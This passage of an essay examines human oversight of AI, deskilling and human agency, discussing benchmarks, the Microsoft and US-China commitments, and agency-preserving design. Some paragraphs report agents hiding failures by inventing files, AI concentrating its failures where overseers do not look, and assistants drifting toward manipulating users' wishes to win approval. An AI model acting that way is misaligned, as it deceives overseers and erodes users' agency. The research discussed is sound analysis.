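These measures take time. If Anneli decided two claims a day from scratch, at 45 minutes each, she would have about 98 seconds for each of the other 238. The office would have to hire more officers or process fewer claims, which would undo part of the saving that led it to buy the system. Planted errors take less time, and they offer practice as well as a test. Airports similarly add fake weapons to luggage X-rays. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They have not tested their safeguards together.

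Mitchell and colleagues suspect that without such measures, bad oversight may lead to worse oversight. Companies often train and evaluate AI agents on whether users approve of the results. If a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, the company counts the approval as a success. Further training could then teach the agent to write more such summaries, which would make careful review even rarer. The researchers recommend checking users' approval against separate measures of how well those users are overseeing the agent.

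Breaks and better screens would not be enough for someone who has lost the underlying skill. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, criticise theories of meaningful human control for assuming that people can always take over. They distinguish attention, which recovers after a rest, from competence that has faded over months or years. People relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but an emergency may not leave them enough time to do so. Their model would therefore transfer responsibility to a person only after she had shown that she could take over. Until then, the developers and the organisation using the system would share it.

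The criticism is only partly fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require designers to find out whether people are able and motivated to do their part in practice. But they do say little about how an office could meet the tracing condition when it introduces a system and stop meeting it five years later without changing anything. Margondai and colleagues cite the fall in detection rates among the Polish endoscopists as clinical evidence of this kind of decline, though the study could not show that AI caused it.

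### If the AI is more reliable than its overseer

This supports the main practical argument for preserving skill. If people must control AI, and control requires competence, they must stay competent. Bainbridge's operators needed their skills because the plant sometimes failed in ways they could fix. The argument is weaker if AI fails less often than the people who check it.

Suppose Anneli has regained her skill, and the system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims. She catches 12 of them, but she also reverses 5% of the 980 correct recommendations, which adds 49 new mistakes. The office ends up with 57 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without her. She would reduce the total only if she reversed fewer than 12 correct recommendations, or about 1.2%. If the system improved to one mistake in 1,000 claims, a single wrong reversal would cancel the benefit of catching it. As the system improves,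 she must be more accurate to improve on it, and even an excellent officer will eventually do more harm than good by overriding it case by case.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose wrongly refusing a disabled person is five times as bad as wrongly paying someone who could work. Anneli should then overturn a refusal whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance it is wrong. This could justify many reversals that turn out to be mistakes. But once the office has decided how much worse a wrongful refusal is, it could build the same preference into the system.

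A high average accuracy can also hide a serious fault. A system that is right 99.9% of the time might make all its mistakes about people with one illness, and every office in the country would repeat them. Anneli would probably not notice, because she sees one file at a time. An auditor who compared refusals across illnesses would be much more likely to notice. Auditing takes skilled people, but a few specialists could do it without an expert at every desk.

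Someone also has to establish that the system is more reliable than people. In Anneli's field, this means comparing its decisions with those that experts make carefully without seeing its answers. If nobody can decide a claim without AI any more, the office has no independent standard for judging the system. Some fields have other standards. Engineers can see whether a bridge stands, and Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though experts still had to vet the formal statement.

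Past reliability is also a poor guide if an AI behaves differently when nobody is watching. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or replacing sources they could not reach. An agent that could predict which work its overseer would skip might confine its failures to that work, and its record would look excellent. Companies can use other AI systems to watch for this, and Wood and Rebera accept that a machine overseer, which never gets tired, is sometimes appropriate. But a company then needs a reason to trust the second system, which might share the first one's faults.

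To the objection that better alignment, meaning AI that more dependably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary, Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, that the law requires oversight now, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. These are good reasons to keep oversight today, but they are less useful for judging whether it will be worth having a person approve individual decisions in ten years.

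Even if AI systems become more reliable, the need for human control is therefore still a reason to keep enough people who can test a system independently, investigate its failures and decide when to stop it. It is a much weaker reason to keep every doctor, programmer or benefits officer in practice. But if auditors learn their trade by deciding ordinary claims, an office that automates all those claims will run out of auditors. To keep training them, it would have to pay some people to do work that the AI could do better.

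The tracing condition also still applies once a system becomes reliable, because someone must still answer for it. But understanding a system is a different skill from doing its job, just as the person responsible for a lift has to know how lifts fail but doesn't need to be good at doing the lift's work themselves.

Even if AI became better than every auditor, people would still have to decide what they owe one another. For example, a system's accuracy cannot settle whether the state should support someone who can work only in some weeks. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons, so people need to understand the subject well enough to have such reasons and to recognise whether the system is serving them. Voters and officials need some general understanding for this, but far less than professional skill.

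### Microsoft's draft code and the Shenzhen talks

Control also depends on whether the machine allows it. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page document is meant to ensure that people keep meaningful control over superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, presented it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

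*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft code sets boundaries for how these models may behave. A model that accepted human control would stop when Anneli pressed the button, but that would not help her know when to press it. The code is meant to guide models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

The debate returned to weapons in November 2026, when President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying, "Humans should always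 be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and said that the understanding was separate from the two countries' competition over AI.

The agreement, as Bessent described it, falls well short of what Article 36 asked for in 2013. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets without reading it is "involved" in the decision, much as Anneli is involved in hers. Under Bessent's description, that officer does not have to know why the system chose each target, or answer for the result. The description also does not define which military actions count as major, so a government could let a drone choose its own targets and call each strike minor. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points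 out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

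## Human agency as a design goal for AI systems

Microsoft's draft code would have AI models accept human control. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an obedient AI can still harm people. They imagine an AI that understands exactly what people intend, tells them the truth, doesn't seek power for itself and does what they ask. They think even this AI could leave people with less and less control over their future unless its designers make human agency a separate goal.

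### How a helpful AI could narrow people's choices

People's intentions change, partly in response to what others offer them. An AI that tries to win people's approval can therefore succeed either by satisfying a difficult wish or by influencing people until they wish for something easier. Simple, predictable wishes take less work to satisfy, so Mitelut and colleagues expect a powerful AI to drift towards changing people's wishes without anyone intending it.

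People may not notice a loss of agency, because they can feel in control of events when they are not, as in psychological experiments that Mitelut and colleagues cite. A person could approve of everything an AI did for her because she had come to want only what it did.

Mitelut and colleagues define agency as having valuable goals to choose from in the future, and the means to achieve them. In their notation, *g*ᵢ is one of the goals open to a person, and *f*(*g*ᵢ, *t*) is its value at time *t*, which depends both on how much it would add to her well-being and on whether she could achieve it. Her total agency *F* is the sum of these values:

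*F*(*t*) = Σ *f*(*g*ᵢ, *t*)

If the AI aimed only to increase this sum, it could destroy one goal as long as it improved another enough. So they score each possible action *a* with a penalty for losses:

*K*(*a*) = Σ *U*ᵢ(*a*) × *f*(*g*ᵢ, *t*+1)

Here *t*+1 is the time after the action. The multiplier *U*ᵢ is 1 if the goal keeps or gains value, and a penalty number ζ (zeta) if it loses value. In the full version, the sum also runs over everyone else the action affects. The AI then chooses the action with the highest value of

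*E*(*H*(*a*), *I*) + *K*(*a*)

where *I* is what the person intends, *H*(*a*) is how highly she would rate the action, and *E* is the AI's estimate of how well the action satisfies her. An AI that is only "intent-aligned" maximises *E* and ignores *K*.

Suppose a doctoral student asks an AI to handle the statistics for her thesis. She could later become a field researcher, which she now values at 6, or a statistician, which she now values at 4. The AI can do all the analysis itself or coach her through it.

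| | AI does the statistics | AI coaches her |
|---|---|---|
| How well this meets her request | 5 | 4 |
| Value of a research career afterwards | 8 | 6 |
| Value of a statistics career afterwards | 2 | 4 |
| Total without a penalty | 15 | 14 |
| Total with ζ = 0 | 13 | 14 |

An intent-aligned AI does the student's statistics because she asked it to. An AI that adds up the value of her future goals, with no penalty for weakening one of them, also does the statistics, since a better thesis helps her research career more than the lost practice hurts her prospects as a statistician. With ζ set to 0, a weakened goal adds nothing to the total, so coaching her scores higher than doing the work for her.

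Mitelut and colleagues say the penalty could be strict enough that no economic gain would make up for a loss of agency. Their formula does not quite achieve this, because the penalty multiplies whatever value the goal has left and so vanishes when nothing is left. With ζ at −1, doing the statistics scores 11. If it ended her chances as a statistician completely, it would score 13, so the greater harm would get the higher score. Designers could fix this by basing the penalty on how much value the goal has lost.

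Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among four actions with the same average reward. Over 10,000 steps, random influences changed how much the person valued each action, but the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever action it estimated the person valued most, and slightly raised that action's value to the person. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet the person ended up choosing a single action almost every time. The AI's influence accumulated because it kept pushing in one direction, whereas the random influences mostly canceled out. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value largely prevented this narrowing.

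The simulation shows that a weak influence can narrow choices. It does not show that real AI systems exert such an influence, because the researchers built it into the model. The simulated person also earned considerably more reward with the AI than without it, which someone who cares only about results might see as an improvement.

A commenter on an online summary, also called *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, objected that people already value having choices, so an AI that learned human values would learn to protect them. The summary's author replied that human values are flexible, and that an AI weighing agency against everything else would gradually sacrifice it. The commenter is right that agency is one human value among others. The reply matters most for an AI that learns values from people's reactions and also influences those reactions.

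### When institutions no longer need people

Even if AI systems support each user's agency, people could still lose influence collectively. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and avoid enraging them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work these people do, citizens can still vote, but the government loses little by ignoring them unless the vote itself can constrain it.

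The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of the incentives that helped create them, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff it.

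Kulveit and colleagues also describe how never-skilling can happen without anyone using AI. When people expect machines to take over a task soon, employers stop training workers for it and students stop studying it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate.

Fixing one institution can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state, which no longer relies on them. Preserving skills would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because even capable doctors and programmers have little bargaining power if nobody needs their work.

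Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. As limits on AI become more expensive, companies and countries also gain more by evading them, which makes the limits harder to maintain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That has been a good assumption so far, but the scenarios also require institutions to replace people almost everywhere, and no country has come close to that.

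### Six tests of an assistant's behaviour

Designers who want to support agency need a way to measure whether they succeed. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, using 500 messages from simulated users for each kind. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies by subtracting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
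|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement the user did not ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
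| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser, for example | 33.0% |

In one test of learning, a student asked why a measure of fit called adjusted R-squared kept falling as she added variables to a regression. She wanted the assistant to walk her through it without explaining it directly. One model asked her what the measure penalises, suggested adding random variables to see what happened, and received full marks. Another explained the answer and scored zero. The typical reply in this category ended by stating the answer.

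These students had asked for guidance, so a low score usually meant that the model had not done what they asked. Models could improve on this test without becoming paternalistic.

More capable models did not consistently do better. The newest ones asked far more clarifying questions, scoring 62% to 81%. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while its later Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values.

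The scores depend on contestable judgements about what agency requires. When 468 people graded some of the same replies, they often disagreed with one another. The o3 model's grades matched their average better than individual graders' did, but that does not make the benchmark's definition of agency correct. Each test consisted of a single message and reply, so the benchmark cannot detect a habit that develops over months. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. Companies have since replaced the models that were tested.

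### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real users instead. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

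The study looked for conversations that could disempower someone by giving her false beliefs, leading her to adopt value judgements that are not really her own, or leading her to act against her values. It mostly measured the potential for these harms, since a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what she does next.

Severe potential was rare. The most common severe kind, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

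Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it. Some said of such messages, "it wasn't me." They had lost authorship of something more personal than an essay or a script. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret an action never return to tell the chatbot.

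The study covered one company's product and looked at each conversation separately. The classifiers made mistakes, though on a test set more than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a person's. Ratings users submitted over the previous year suggested that the potential for disempowerment was rising, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people had begun sending feedback.

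The definition also leaves out most deskilling. For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, make their own value judgements or act on them. The study therefore finds little disempowerment in conversations about software, although Shen and Tamkin found that people learned less when they programmed with AI. A low rate of disempowerment in this study is not evidence that users are keeping their skills.

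### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies have begun to write rules about dependence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic trains its models on, says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, so Claude can simply write it. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, Claude should take that into account. Under the constitution, Claude should also help people reason well and reach their own conclusions.

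OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells a model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own. A section added in October 2025 discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has told a mathematics tutor to give hints. If a student orders the tutor to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints.

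Both companies therefore let users choose slower help, but neither makes it the default. A programmer who needs to use an unfamiliar library and doesn't mention wanting to learn it will probably get finished code. Liu and colleagues wanted assistants to consider users' later abilities even when users don't ask them to.

Written rules also do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to report the differences it finds. Neither company has published a trial showing that these rules help users keep a skill.

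### Routing work to people so that they learn

A user can ask an assistant for a lesson, but an employee may have no such choice if an AI system assigns the work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out a framework for AI agents that divide large jobs among other agents and people. They propose that such systems sometimes give people tasks an AI could do more efficiently.

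For experienced workers, the aim is to keep existing skills in use, so the system might ask them to explain a judgement or predict how a plan could fail before they approve it. For junior workers, it would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that level. It might start by supplying a template or doing part of the work, then help less as the person improves.

A company's AI might assign 200 software faults a week. It could give a trainee five that she can almost fix alone, with an outline of the likely cause, and a few months later give her similar faults without the outline. If each fault takes her three hours, the five take 15 hours of her week, though an AI could have fixed them all in a morning. Her employer pays for that time so that she will later be able to judge the AI's repairs.

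Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the idea, but a company that already assigns tasks by software could do so easily. It could randomly vary how many tasks trainees get, then compare how well they work without AI a year later. However, the system would have to monitor people closely to choose suitable tasks. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking algorithmic management, such as the systems that direct ride-hailing drivers, to stress and worse jobs. Managers could also use records of people's progress to decide whom to dismiss.

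### The objection that this is paternalistic

An accountant who needs a spreadsheet formula ten minutes before a meeting wants the formula, not a hint. She has decided to spend her effort elsewhere, and an assistant that overrules that choice reduces her agency in the ordinary sense, because she can no longer act effectively on her own goal. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer assistants that score low on some of their tests. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own, "however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them."

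The objection is especially damaging to Mitelut and colleagues, who would rely more on AI systems than on people to judge what will happen to human agency. They even suggest that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer. People who handed over that choice would lose much of what the proposal is meant to protect.

One reply is to let users opt in. A student might tell her assistant on Sunday to give only hints until Friday's exam, then demand an answer on Thursday night. If the assistant holds her to Sunday's instruction, it is enforcing her own decision. She could still cancel the instruction, perhaps after an hour's delay to keep her from doing so on a passing impulse.

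Opting in works only for people who know they have a problem. Some of the chess players who could ask for moves might have welcomed a limit, but the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot were unaware of their loss and would have seen no reason for one. An assistant could reach more people like these students by asking users once whether they want to learn a subject or just get answers, and remembering the reply.

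Another reply is that people's immediate wishes can differ from what they endorse on reflection. The user feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied supports this distinction. Users rated conversations with the potential to disempower them above average, but ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often with regret. However, a developer can abuse the distinction by claiming to know what users would want if they thought harder. A user's actual instruction is safer evidence than a model's guess about what she would endorse on reflection.

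### Which abilities to protect

No assistant can preserve every ability, and Mitelut and colleagues' formula includes no way to weigh one against another. They also concede that calculating an action's effects on everyone's future choices may be impossible. As a shortcut, they suggest AI systems check their actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, similarly want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

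Human rights would help an AI recognise serious harms, such as helping a government silence its critics. They offer little guidance on everyday skills. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to education, to take part in cultural life and to share in scientific progress, but it does not specify whether a biologist should be able to fit her own statistical models.

The simplest approach to skills that matter mainly to the person who has them is to let that person choose whether to maintain them. This does not work for skills other people depend on. If every trainee doctor preferred to let AI read scans, the hospital might have nobody able to check the AI's work, so professions and employers would have to set some minimum requirements. An AI company is poorly placed to decide those requirements for every occupation, though it could build the settings a hospital needs.

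### Slower work and commercial pressure

Mitelut and colleagues admit that protecting agency would make AI slower and more expensive, and offer no solution. The cost depends on how widely the protection applies. Giving a trainee five tasks out of 200 is affordable for many companies, but making every user attempt every question first would remove much of the reason to use AI. Competition could lead companies to drop even the cheaper protection. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to skip costly safety checks to undercut one another, and propose mandatory minimum checks for sensitive tasks, but nobody has proposed an equally precise minimum for human practice.

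Training an AI system on users' approval could make it more disempowering. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts chosen to provoke disempowering behaviour, then used a preference model, which predicts what people will like, to select among them. Selecting the preferred replies did not much change how common disempowering ones were. The preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it did not simply reproduce users' ratings, but it also gave users little protection against disempowering replies.

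A company could instead ask users a month later whether the help had been good for them. Their answers would be closer to what they endorse on reflection, but would take longer to collect and wouldn't reveal losses that users hadn't noticed. The company would also need a reason to act on the answers. A university or hospital might provide one by paying for tools that teach, since it will later depend on its trainees' skills.
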